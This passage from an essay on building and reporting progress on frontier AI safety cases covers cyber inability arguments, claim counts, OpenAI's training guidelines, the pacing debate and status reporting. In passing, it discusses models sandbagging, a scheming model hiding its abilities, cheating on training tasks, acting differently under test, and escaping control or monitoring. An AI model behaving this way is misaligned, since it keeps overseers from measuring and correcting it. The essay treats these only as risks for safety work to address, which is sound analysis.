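1. **From the objective to risk models.** A risk model names an attacker, a method and a target. In the main example, the AI model helps a technical non-expert find or exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure as well as a "cybersecurity apprentice" could.
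2. **From risk models to proxy tasks.** A proxy task is a test that stands in for the real attack. The template uses two sets of capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model has to find a piece of text hidden in a computer system. The developer must show that these exercises predict real-world skill, and that the pass marks match what people at each skill level can do.
3. **From proxy tasks to results.** The developer runs the exercises in several set-ups, such as a fully automated test or an experiment in which people work with the model. It must also argue that the tests drew out the model's full ability. They might not have done so because the testers made too little effort, or because the model was sandbagging, which means underperforming on purpose.

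The template develops one risk model in detail and gives a few others as illustrations. A developer would have to add the remaining risk models, specify how it will release its AI model, write the protocols, run the tests and enter the results. Three of the sideclaims are assumptions without evidence. One of these is true by definition, because every attack is either conventional or novel. The other two are claims that the template covers every relevant aspect of the proxy tasks and every key reason why a test might understate an AI model's ability.

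Goemans and colleagues also list eight defeaters and suggest responses to some of them:

| Defeater | Suggested response |
|---|---|
| A novel attack may do harm faster than the developer can notice and respond | None |
| Developers have strong incentives not to shut a model down | None |
| Some attack methods are secret, so the list of risk models may have gaps | Work with national cybersecurity authorities |
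| Evaluators may choose tasks that the model does badly | Outside validation or a task standard |
| Combined test scores may not reflect the full range of real-world ability | Outside validation or a task standard |
| Other people may find better ways to draw out a model's ability and keep them secret | Cautious thresholds |
| Some attackers, such as states, may have better data for fine-tuning the model | Cautious thresholds |
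| A sudden jump in ability may let a scheming model hide what it can do | Track how ability grows across a family of models |

Six of the eight defeaters, or 75%, have a suggested response. But either of the other two could defeat the branch for novel attacks on its own. Goemans and colleagues say a full safety case should address every defeater, and they call for research into which matter most.

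### How many claims would it take?

The template can give a rough idea of how many claims a finished cyber case would contain. Assume that every risk model needs the same supporting claims as the worked example. Each test set-up then brings six claims: one about the set-up, one about the result, and four about whether the test drew out the model's full ability. Each set of tasks adds two more, each risk model adds five, and there are five at the top of the case. With *r* risk models, *t* sets of tasks for each and *s* set-ups for each set of tasks,

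number of claims = 5 + *r* × [5 + *t* × (2 + 6*s*)].

With two sets of tasks for each risk model and three set-ups for each set, the totals are:

| Risk models | Claims |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50 |
| 3 | 140 |
| 6 | 275 |
| 10 | 455 |

Suppose a team identifies three risk models and supports all 140 claims in its safety case. An outside expert then points out three more that the team should have included, and the case now needs 275 claims. The claim that the list of risk models was adequate has failed, and so have the two higher-level claims that depend on it. That leaves 137 of 275 claims supported, so the figure falls from 100% to about 50%.

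Goemans and colleagues have a partial answer. A developer needs to test only the "easiest" risk models, which require the least sophisticated capabilities. If the AI model can't help with a basic attack, it probably can't help with an advanced one either. This makes the list of risk models to test much shorter, but the developer has to know which attacks are easiest for an AI model, which may not be the ones easiest for people.

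Because frontier models are opaque and can do so many things, a developer can't easily show that any safety analysis is complete. "Safety cases for frontier AI" calls this uncertainty "perhaps the core challenge" for frontier AI safety cases, and gives "How many evaluation setups are enough?" as an example of a question that often stays open.

The cyber case would also be only one part of a full safety case. Other parts would cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons and loss of control, and the full case would need a sideclaim that the list of risks is complete and that the risks are acceptable in combination. In 2024, Goemans and colleagues did not think anyone could yet write such a case for a frontier model.

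### When the model is too capable

An inability argument only works while the model is unable to do the harm. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) reported preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. A developer with a model like that will probably need a different argument.

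*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes four kinds of safety argument. A developer can argue that its model is unable to cause a catastrophe (inability), that safeguards would stop the model from causing one (control), or that the model would behave well even though it could do harm (trustworthiness). For much more powerful systems, the developer might rely on the judgement of AI advisers that have proved credible (deference).

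Changing the kind of argument in a safety case changes the list of claims it needs. Suppose a team has supported 130 of the 140 claims in an inability case when a test shows that the model can do what the case says it cannot. Coverage is 93%, but supporting the other ten claims won't help, because the case's main claim is now probably false. If the team switches to a control argument, it can reuse some of its work on risk models, but it also needs claims about monitoring, access and what happens if the model tries to get around its safeguards. The 93% figure overstated how close the team was to a sound argument, although the team could not have known that before the test.

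### OpenAI's guidelines for training

The template is meant for decisions about release. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposes applying the idea earlier, by requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for what it does. Ideally the documentation would amount to a full safety case, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star". OpenAI acknowledges that it is hard to make safety cases as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

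The guidelines cover technical safeguards, operational practices, and investigations of misalignment incidents, in which a model acts against its developer's intentions. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report by 卜 (Bu) for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes each area in more detail. The technical safeguards cover alignment training, containment and monitoring. For example, developers should repair flawed training tasks that a model could cheat on, keep tamper-proof records of what models do, and track whether a model changes its behaviour when it recognises a test. If nobody acknowledges a priority alert within a set time, training pauses automatically.

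In the operational part, someone from another team looks for flaws in the safety case, independently assesses the risk, and writes a dissent report. The training team has to respond. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any of them can veto the run. The company should have a plan to pause all affected runs at once if someone later finds a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security vulnerability. After a serious incident, researchers should look for the root cause and publish their conclusions.

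Bu mentions no completion criterion, such as a minimum score or a required share of finished claims. The decision depends on whether the reviewers accept the argument. A single veto can stop a run no matter how much of the documentation is finished, which suits an argument in which every claim must hold. But the reviewers all work for the same company, so they may share blind spots and reasons to continue.

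The process also needs people who are willing to object. In their October letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni say that their recent dismissal from OpenAI has left former colleagues afraid to speak openly. Wang had co-led the company's safety cases programme. The letter gives only their side, but if they are right, a dissent report with few objections may reflect caution among staff rather than a sound case.

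### Could anybody write the argument?

OpenAI's guidelines appeared during a wider debate about "pacing", or deliberately controlling how fast AI develops. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026) reports that more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support work on the tools needed for pacing. Under one proposal, safety-case-based pacing, a company would have to argue convincingly that a model won't cause harm or escape human control before deploying it. If outside auditors were not convinced, the company would have to halt development until it had addressed their concerns.

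The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) on 30 November 2026. Westover argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Auditors would therefore have to make judgements without clear principles, under heavy pressure to let development continue. Westover expects that they would approve dangerous models, and that companies would carry on as before "with a stamp of approval".

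If Westover is right, nobody knows the denominator of a completion percentage for such a model. Suppose a team has to show that its model will not escape human control. It writes ten subclaims about training, containment and monitoring, and a sideclaim that these ten are enough. With the parent claim, that makes 12 claims. The team supports all ten subclaims and reports that the argument is 83% complete. But whether the ten are enough is the unsolved scientific question. The argument might need 50 more claims, or no list of this kind might be enough.

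Westover also argues that even a perfect test of whether a deployment is dangerous would be a poor way to decide how fast to develop AI. An AI company can create danger before deploying anything, for instance if somebody steals its research. Waiting for a dangerous model before slowing down is like waiting to brake until the car is near a cliff. A safety case limited to deployment could therefore be complete and correct but still omit some of the risk from the company's work.

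The essay is very recent, and no defender of safety-case-based pacing seems to have replied to it directly. Several published positions bear on the disagreement:

- Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that the size of AI's risks depends on the choices of developers and societies. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, also writes that he believes it is possible to build AI safely and that the company would stop if it came to believe otherwise.
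- Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, replies that researchers are more than a year or two away from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI.
- Goemans and colleagues, writing two years earlier, argued that even an imperfect safety case makes a developer's reasoning more rigorous and shows where people disagree.

Amodei proposes other measures alongside safety cases. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists several, including required risk assessments, audits, outside evaluators with the same access as employees, and a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement.

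A defender could also say that the burden of proof is on the company, so if nobody can write a compelling case, the auditors should say no and the model should not be released. Westover answers that pressure would keep the auditors from saying no. The two sides could therefore agree that current arguments are weak and still disagree about how auditors would behave.

There is some evidence that a company will stop without a complete theory of safety. In August 2026 OpenAI said it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, and was holding back its largest planned run until it had more evidence of alignment. But OpenAI made this decision itself, after a security incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, so it doesn't show that auditors could force a company to stop when it wanted to continue.

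Leicht (2026) argues in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that it is easy to support pacing AI in general but much harder to defend any particular mechanism. Westover's suggestions include a six-month delay before companies can use a new model for AI research. Progress through that delay is easy to express as a percentage (three months is 50%), but the percentage does not measure the model's safety.

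### What companies report instead

Many AI companies have policies for deciding whether a model is safe enough to develop or release. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the AI evaluation non-profit METR, counts twelve such policies. The policies call for evaluations at several points, typically during training and before and after deployment. Companies use the results to help decide whether to go ahead, and with what safeguards.

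OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for instance, describes three tiers of dangerous capability for each of three kinds of risk. For cyberattacks, a Tier 1 model gives roughly the help available from public sources, or some technical help with known methods. A Tier 2 model can automate attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. A Tier 3 model can, for example, find and exploit unknown weaknesses in many well-defended critical systems without human help.

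Before deployment, OpenAI runs tests to see whether the model may have reached a new tier. It then makes what it calls a "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". It may treat the model as having crossed a threshold if it can't rule that out. If the remaining risk is too high, it does not deploy the model without further safeguards.

A tier measures how dangerous a model's capabilities are, so it can't show how much of the safety argument is finished. A model that moves from Tier 1 to Tier 3 usually needs a stronger argument. One Tier 3 model could also have tested safeguards while another has none.

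Even if progress is expressed as a percentage, someone has to make a yes-or-no decision. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards. OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, also leaves room for judgement. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) explains that the law relies on companies to design their own ways of managing risk and to disclose the evidence behind them, and lets government bodies check what the companies say. OpenAI publishes its *Frontier Governance Framework* partly to comply with this law. The government can learn about risks and incidents under SB 53 without first settling what a complete safety argument would contain, and *Trust but Verify* describes no requirement to report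 a completion percentage.

No AI company, evaluator or regulator seems to publish a completion percentage for a frontier AI safety case, though some may keep one privately. Nothing in OpenAI's documents resembles Aurora's "97% closed".

*On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* quotes OpenAI's early promise to keep "scorecards" for its models and update them continually. The scorecards rated each kind of risk from low to critical. The commentary also warns that if safety requirements become check boxes, a company can easily tick them all without becoming safer.

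*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) describes a more recent plan, in which developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate at each of a series of capability thresholds. Perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, would help show when a model had reached a threshold. The proposal doesn't settle where the thresholds should be or how a developer would pass the first check. OpenAI could therefore measure a model's progress toward a threshold before anyone knew how to measure progress toward completing its safety case.

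### How evidence goes out of date

Changes to an AI model or its use can make good evidence obsolete within weeks. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* requires the company, when it accepts a risk, to record foreseeable conditions under which its reasons may no longer hold. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, the company also commits under EU rules to consider at least every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models. It must revise a report if further training changes a model's capabilities or a new integration increases the risk.

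A new model can make existing safeguards insufficient, as happened with Astra. OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on what it considered its riskiest work, mainly frontier training runs and internal use of frontier models. It did not monitor all training and use of models with tools. It expanded the monitoring after the Hugging Face incident, and on 7 August it concluded that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities. It then required monitoring whenever Astra used tools and applied its strictest security requirements to work involving Astra. A significant number of research workloads had to stay paused until they met the new standard.

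Suppose a company runs 50 workloads, considers 20 of them risky, and monitors all 20. This supports the claim that it monitors every risky workload. A more capable model then makes all 50 risky. The company now monitors only 40% of its risky workloads, although it hasn't switched off any monitoring and its old records are still accurate.

Goemans and colleagues note that a model's test performance can improve greatly with a web browser, software that lets it work through a task in steps, or fine-tuning on specialised data. A low score without these additions is therefore weak evidence about what the model can do with them.

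Better methods of drawing out a model's ability create a deeper problem for inability arguments. These arguments depend on test results showing the most a model can do, but OpenAI's framework treats a single round of testing as a lower bound on what the model might do in the real world. Goemans and colleagues recommend cautious thresholds to allow for this. For example, if a model becomes dangerous when it can solve 50% of the tasks in a set, the developer might set the threshold at 30%. The model might score 20% at first, then 35% a year later when somebody finds a better method. It would no longer be below the threshold, but the developer would have found out before it reached the dangerous level. If the new method had raised the score to 55%, the margin would have been too small.

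Expectations about models can go out of date as well. In 2024 Goemans and colleagues thought it very unlikely that the frontier models of the time could sandbag. OpenAI's framework now lists a model that "may subtly underperform when instructed" as an example of its lowest tier for loss of control. Underperforming when instructed is different from deciding to do it strategically, but a developer can no longer support the claim that a model isn't sandbagging just by saying that models lack the ability.

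Parts of a safety case can still apply to a new model. In the 140-claim cyber case, the evidence that the tasks resemble real attacks may carry over, and so may the emergency protocol. The test results don't, and neither does the evidence that the tests drew out the old model's full ability. Without these, 101 of the 140 claims lose their support, either directly or because they depend on claims that have lost theirs. The other 39 claims (28%) still stand, but 22 of them are assumptions that never had any evidence.

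If the team can restore ten claims a week, it will need just over ten weeks to get back to 100%. If a new model arrives every eight weeks, the figure will climb to about 85% and then fall back to 28% each time. Automated testing could speed up the work, but the team would have to check that the tests still drew out the full ability of each new model.

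## How to report progress

People usually ask how far along a safety case is because they have a decision to make. A manager may want to move staff to the part furthest behind, and a regulator may have to decide whether a trial can go ahead. Several simple summaries help with these decisions more than a percentage alone, though each leaves something out.

### Claims listed by status

The simplest alternative is to list the claims and give each one a status. Four statuses are enough for most of the seven-day fragment: no evidence, evidence awaiting review, evidence accepted and evidence challenged. Suppose the team has rehearsed its revision protocol and a reviewer has accepted the results. The shutdown drill succeeded, but the reviewer doubts that executives would follow the protocol in a real emergency. The team has timed the handovers between activities, but nobody has reviewed the timings.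 Work on monitoring has not started. The seven-day claim is unsupported because it depends on the others.

A manager can see from this list that detection needs attention. Two of the three activities, revision and removal, have evidence (67%), but a reviewer has accepted evidence for only one of the five claims (20%).

Few people will read a list of several hundred claims, so a team may want to print only the unfinished ones, as AdvoCATE does. Indenting each claim under the one it supports also helps, because a flat list doesn't show which unfinished claims are keeping others from being finished.

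Colours make a long list easier to scan but can mislead. In AdvoCATE, as Denney and colleagues describe it, a claim can be red because it states a high-level requirement, because it concerns a hazard or because the risk is high. None of these reasons means the claim is unfinished. Bloomfield and Rushby's software colours claims by confidence, using thresholds the user chooses, so lowering a threshold can turn a diagram green.

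The items on the list should be claims, not parts of a document. Kelly (2003), in *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Management*, warns that an organisation can have a document called the safety case without having a convincing argument. He lists ten sections that such documents typically contain. Two of them, on measures to reduce risk and on safety analysis, hold what he calls the heart of the argument about the product. A team that had written only the other eight could report that its document was 80% complete.

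### Open doubts, with a severity and an owner

A list of open defeaters is more useful to a reviewer, because it shows why the team can't yet rely on some of its evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby sort the doubts that remain in a case into three levels of severity:

- A **significant** doubt poses an unacceptable risk on its own, so the team has to remove or reduce it.
- A **minor** doubt is acceptable on its own, but many of them together might not be.
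- A **negligible** doubt poses so little risk that even many of the same kind would be acceptable.

Their software can report how many doubts are at each level. It stores the levels as 4, 3 and 2, and uses 1 for a doubt whose severity nobody has assessed. Anyone who averaged these numbers would therefore treat an unassessed doubt as milder than a negligible one. A report should show unassessed doubts separately, since any of them might be significant.

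The middle level needs a total as well as a list. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of static analysis that produces many warnings, which human reviewers dismiss as false alarms. If some of the dismissals are wrong, each fault left in place may cause a failure only rarely, but together the faults could cause failures unacceptably often.

Each open doubt also needs an owner, a named person who has to resolve it by a certain date. Gohar and colleagues' defeater cards have no field for an owner, and to protect privacy they identify the people who raised and assessed a doubt only by expertise. A team that uses the cards to manage its work would have to add that field.

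A count of open doubts alone would not show how severe each one is or who is responsible for it. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest counting the defeaters that developers and assessors have proposed and examined, as a sign of their diligence, though a team could pad that count too.

### The weakest claim and the work remaining

When every claim in a branch must hold, a report can name the claim with the least support. In the seven-day fragment, this is the detection claim, which has no evidence. A manager can then see where more work could help most, and it is hard to make the report look better by finishing easy claims elsewhere.

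A report that names only the weakest claim doesn't show how strong the others are. In Barrett and colleagues' hypothetical example, confidence in detection is 48%. If revision, removal and sequence were certain, confidence in the seven-day claim would also be 48%. If revision and removal were at 50% each and sequence were still certain, it would be 12%, although detection would still be the weakest claim. A report could instead name the three weakest claims, and it should say when another claim could replace a weak one.

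To set a budget, a manager needs an estimate of the remaining effort, which is more direct than a percentage. Such estimates work best for familiar tasks. The team might know that building and testing the monitoring will take about 30 person-days, but not how long a fix would take if the test fails. The team should then report the 30 person-days and say that it has no estimate for the rest.

Barrett and colleagues include overoptimistic planning in their checklist of possible defeaters. They recommend basing estimates on similar work elsewhere. In their hypothetical example, a developer talks to safety engineers at another company and then doubles its estimate for validating a scoring rule.

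### Which doubt to investigate first

A list of doubts doesn't show where to start. Barrett and colleagues propose ranking them in three steps:

1. Start with doubts that threaten the logic of the argument, such as a challenge to a reasoning step.
2. Next, take those that would force the widest changes to the system or the argument if they turned out to be right.
3. Give each of the remaining doubts a score, and start with the highest.

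The first two steps avoid wasted work, such as spending a month checking a test result and then restructuring the argument so that it no longer uses the test.

The score combines the probability that the doubt is right, the impact on confidence in the top claim if the doubt turns out to be wrong, and the effort of finding out. Each is a number from 0 to 1 with its own weight *w*:

score = (*w*ₚ × probability + *w*ᵢ × impact) ÷ (*w*ₑ × effort).

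Barrett and colleagues apply it to the two defeaters in the seven-day fragment, with invented inputs and every weight set to 1:

| | Attacks may go unnoticed for weeks | Executives may ignore the shutdown protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that the doubt is right | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Impact if it is wrong | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| Effort to investigate | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Score | (0.75 + 0.08) ÷ 0.6 = 1.38 | (0.65 + 0.03) ÷ 0.8 = 0.85 |

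The team would therefore investigate the doubt about unnoticed attacks first. The impact hardly affects this order, since the scores without it would be 1.25 and 0.81. The doubt about executives would come first only if its impact reached about 0.46, but even complete certainty about removal would raise confidence in the seven-day claim by only about 0.14, from 0.17 to 0.31.

Barrett and colleagues point out that the impacts are about a tenth the size of the probabilities, and advise teams to test how much the ranking depends on the weights. With a weight of 10 on impact, the scores would be 2.58 and 1.19, and impact would account for about half of the first score and a third of the second. The order would stay the same here but could change in other cases. With equal weights and equal effort, a doubt with a probability of 0.75 and an impact of 0.01 ranks above one with a probability of 0.60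 and an impact of 0.14.

Changing the weight on effort, *w*ₑ, never affects the order of the scores, because it divides every score by the same amount. Barrett and colleagues suggest that a team with few resources may care more about effort and can set the weights accordingly. To make effort count for more, the team would need a different formula, such as one that divides by the square of the effort.

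The score also doesn't measure severity. A doubt with a probability of 0.1, no impact and an effort of 0.05 scores 2.0, well above either doubt in the table. Dealing with it first may make sense because it takes so little effort, but a manager who saw only the scores might think it was the most serious problem in the case.

It isn't always clear which step a doubt belongs to. Barrett and colleagues go straight to scoring both defeaters, but note that a more rigorous analysis might not. The doubt about executives challenges the sideclaim that the shutdown drill was representative, and that sideclaim justifies the inference from the drill to the removal claim. On that reading, the doubt threatens the argument's logic and should come first, whatever its score.

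The method also assumes that the doubts are independent. If the team confirmed that attacks go unnoticed, it might make the model less able to devise novel attacks, and the shutdown protocol would then matter less. Barrett and colleagues leave such cases to future work. Ranking the doubts matters less when different people can investigate them at the same time, as they probably could here.

### Reports tied to decisions

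Teams on British defence projects have long reported on unfinished safety cases by issuing them in stages. *Building a preliminary safety case* describes a Ministry of Defence software standard that called for at least three versions: a preliminary one after the requirements were defined and reviewed, an interim one after the initial design and early validation, and an operational one covering the software's use in service.

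The ministry's current guidance ties reports to decisions about the whole system. ASEMS's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), part of the ministry's online manual for managing safety, defines a safety case report as a summary of the argument and evidence that also documents progress against the safety programme. It requires a report at five points or more:

| Decision | What the report has to do |
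|---|---|
| Approve the full business case | Set out the safety issues and a strategy for dealing with them |
| Accept the system | Show that it achieves the agreed level of safety, or that the project has identified solutions |
| Begin user trials | Show that risks to people and facilities are under control |
| Begin production | Confirm that production has not made the design less safe |
| Bring the system into service | Confirm that the necessary facilities, training and support are in place |

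The same safety case can be ready for one decision and not for another. Before user trials, the operating instructions and training can be incomplete, as long as the people in the trial are safe. A single completion percentage can't show this, because it uses the same denominator for every decision.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) write in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* that developers and assessors can stop working on a case when they are confident that no remaining doubt could change the decision. Combined with staged reports, this test helps a team decide which doubts to resolve now, since a doubt that would rule out a public release may not rule out a small trial.

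Projects sometimes have to pass a stage with information missing. ASEMS allows this with "caveats", or limits on how people may use the system. It lists questions for the person responsible: how those affected will learn about the limits, how somebody will enforce them, whether they create new hazards or make existing ones worse, and whether several limits could interact and reduce safety. ASEMS also says that nobody should rush these questions because of pressure to reach the milestone.

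Suppose the developer in the seven-day example wants to test its monitoring in a trial that only 50 vetted users may access. The developer can enforce this limit through its account system, but it should also check whether a user could pass the model's output to somebody outside the trial. In the trial report, the developer would have to argue that 50 vetted users pose an acceptable risk without tested monitoring, which is a different claim from the one about public release.

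Stages have drawbacks too. A problem that appears just after one report may go unreported until the next, and a scheduled date puts pressure on people to approve. For large systems, the ministry also uses a Safety Case Maturity Tool, which compares a report with a generic "ideal" safety case and collects the results on a dashboard. The tool can help a team notice gaps, but a reader still has to judge whether they matter for the next decision.

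### What to show an executive

The person who decides whether to deploy an AI system may have little technical background and little time. Barrett and colleagues recommend giving this reader a diagram that separately shows the quality of the evidence, the quality of the argument, the degree of scientific agreement and the calculated confidence in the top claim. They use "agreement" to mean that people with different incentives, including outsiders such as regulators, have thoroughly reviewed the case.

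Keeping the four separate prevents a good argument from hiding poor evidence, as it could in a weighted average. Barrett and colleagues give an example diagram with a low calculated confidence, and they expect an executive to ask why. The case may have a serious weakness, or it may just be long enough for small doubts to have added up, so the diagram needs an explanation beside it. If an unfinished case has an open defeater against the top claim or anything beneath it, the space for confidence should stay blank.

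They also recommend defining the words in the top claim. For example, "unacceptable risk" might mean that the probability of losses above a stated dollar amount exceeds a stated level. They advise stating the chance that a harm will happen, not the chance that it won't, because people are more willing to accept a treatment with "a 90% chance of no side effects" than one with a 10% chance of side effects. Completion figures may have a similar effect. Readers are more likely to ask what is still open if a safety case is described as "3% open" than if it is described as "97% closed".

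Bloomfield and Rushby would have the evaluator of a safety case finish with a "sentencing statement", a written judgement in the first person. It opens with one of three verdicts: that the system is adequately safe, that it is unsafe, or that the case is insufficient to make a judgement. The evaluator then explains why the judgement is sound, under headings such as these:

- how well the evaluator understands the system and what depends on the decision
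- whether there is a clear line of reasoning from the evidence to the claim
- whether the evidence is sufficient
- which doubts the evaluator has explored
- what evidence would disprove the claim
- how the evaluator has dealt with biases and fallacies

The third verdict matters most for an unfinished case, because it lets an evaluator decline to approve a system without calling it unsafe. Barrett and colleagues' example of a statement for frontier AI includes only the favourable verdict, so a company that adapts it should restore the other two. Having to write an explanation would also have made it harder for the adviser on the Nimrod's safety case to sign it off without reading the reports.

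Nobody seems to have tested the diagram or the statement on the people who would read them. Barrett and colleagues say such visuals need formal evaluation through randomised trials, focus groups or usability studies, and that the designers should stay out of the feedback rounds, but they report no such test of their own. In 2022, Bloomfield and Rushby were still experimenting with software to help evaluators write the statement.

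A basic test would be easy to run. Researchers could describe the same unfinished safety case to two groups of managers, giving one group a percentage and the other the diagram and statement, then ask both whether the system was ready and what was holding it up. Until somebody does this, we know that the diagram and statement include information a percentage leaves out, but not whether they help readers make better decisions.

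### When a percentage is acceptable

A percentage can still be useful for planning, if it meets four conditions:

1. Its name describes the work it counts, such as "claims with accepted evidence", and not "safety" or "readiness".
2. It refers to a particular version of the list of items, with a date.
3. The report shows which items the team has added, removed or reopened since the last version.
4. Anything that blocks the next decision appears beside it.

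Suppose that in January, 15 of a team's 20 claims have accepted evidence. In February, a reviewer reopens one of the 15, and the team adds five new claims, one of which has its evidence accepted. That leaves 15 of 25 claims with accepted evidence, so the figure falls from 75% to 60%. The February report could read: "15 of 25 claims have accepted evidence (60%). On January's list, the figure is 14 of 20 (70%). We added five claims and reopened one. The reopened claim blocks the trial."

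That takes four sentences instead of one number, but a reader can see that one claim has gone backwards, that most of the fall comes from new claims, and that the trial can't start yet.

### A one-page status report

The report below applies this advice to the seven-day fragment. The claims, the two doubts and the possible remedies come from Barrett and colleagues, and the other details are invented.

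*Seven-day claim: status on 1 March (claim list, version 3)*

We request approval for a four-week trial with 50 vetted users. The argument that this trial is safe is in a separate report. The case does not yet support a public release.

| Claim | Status | Still needed |
|---|---|---|
| Seven-day claim | Unsupported | Detection, removal and sequence |
| Detection within 1 day | No evidence | Build and test the monitoring |
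| Revision within 5 days | Evidence accepted | Nothing at present |
| Removal within 1 day | Evidence challenged | Resolve the doubt about executives |
| No delay between activities | Evidence awaiting review | Weekend timings |

| Open doubt | Severity | Owner and date | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novel attacks may go unnoticed for weeks | Significant | Head of monitoring, 15 April | Test the monitoring on attacks invented by outsiders. If it misses them, reduce the model's ability to devise novel attacks. |
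| Executives may ignore the shutdown protocol | Significant | Chair of the board's safety committee, 31 March | Decide whether an independent authority should oversee shutdown decisions. |

*Work done:* Two of the three activities have evidence (67%), one of them under challenge. The list is unchanged since February.

*Work remaining:* About 30 person-days to build and test the monitoring. There is no estimate for fixing it if the test fails.

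*Confidence in the seven-day claim:* No figure while the two doubts are open.

The evaluator cannot judge from this case whether the system is safe for public release. A failed monitoring test would disprove the detection claim.

The chair of the safety committee is responsible for resolving the second doubt, because executives should not decide whether they themselves can be trusted to follow the protocol.

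On the same day, the team could have reported that the fragment was "67% complete". A manager who saw only that figure might assign more engineers to finish the remaining third. Those engineers could build the monitoring sooner, but they couldn't settle who should have the power to shut the system down.
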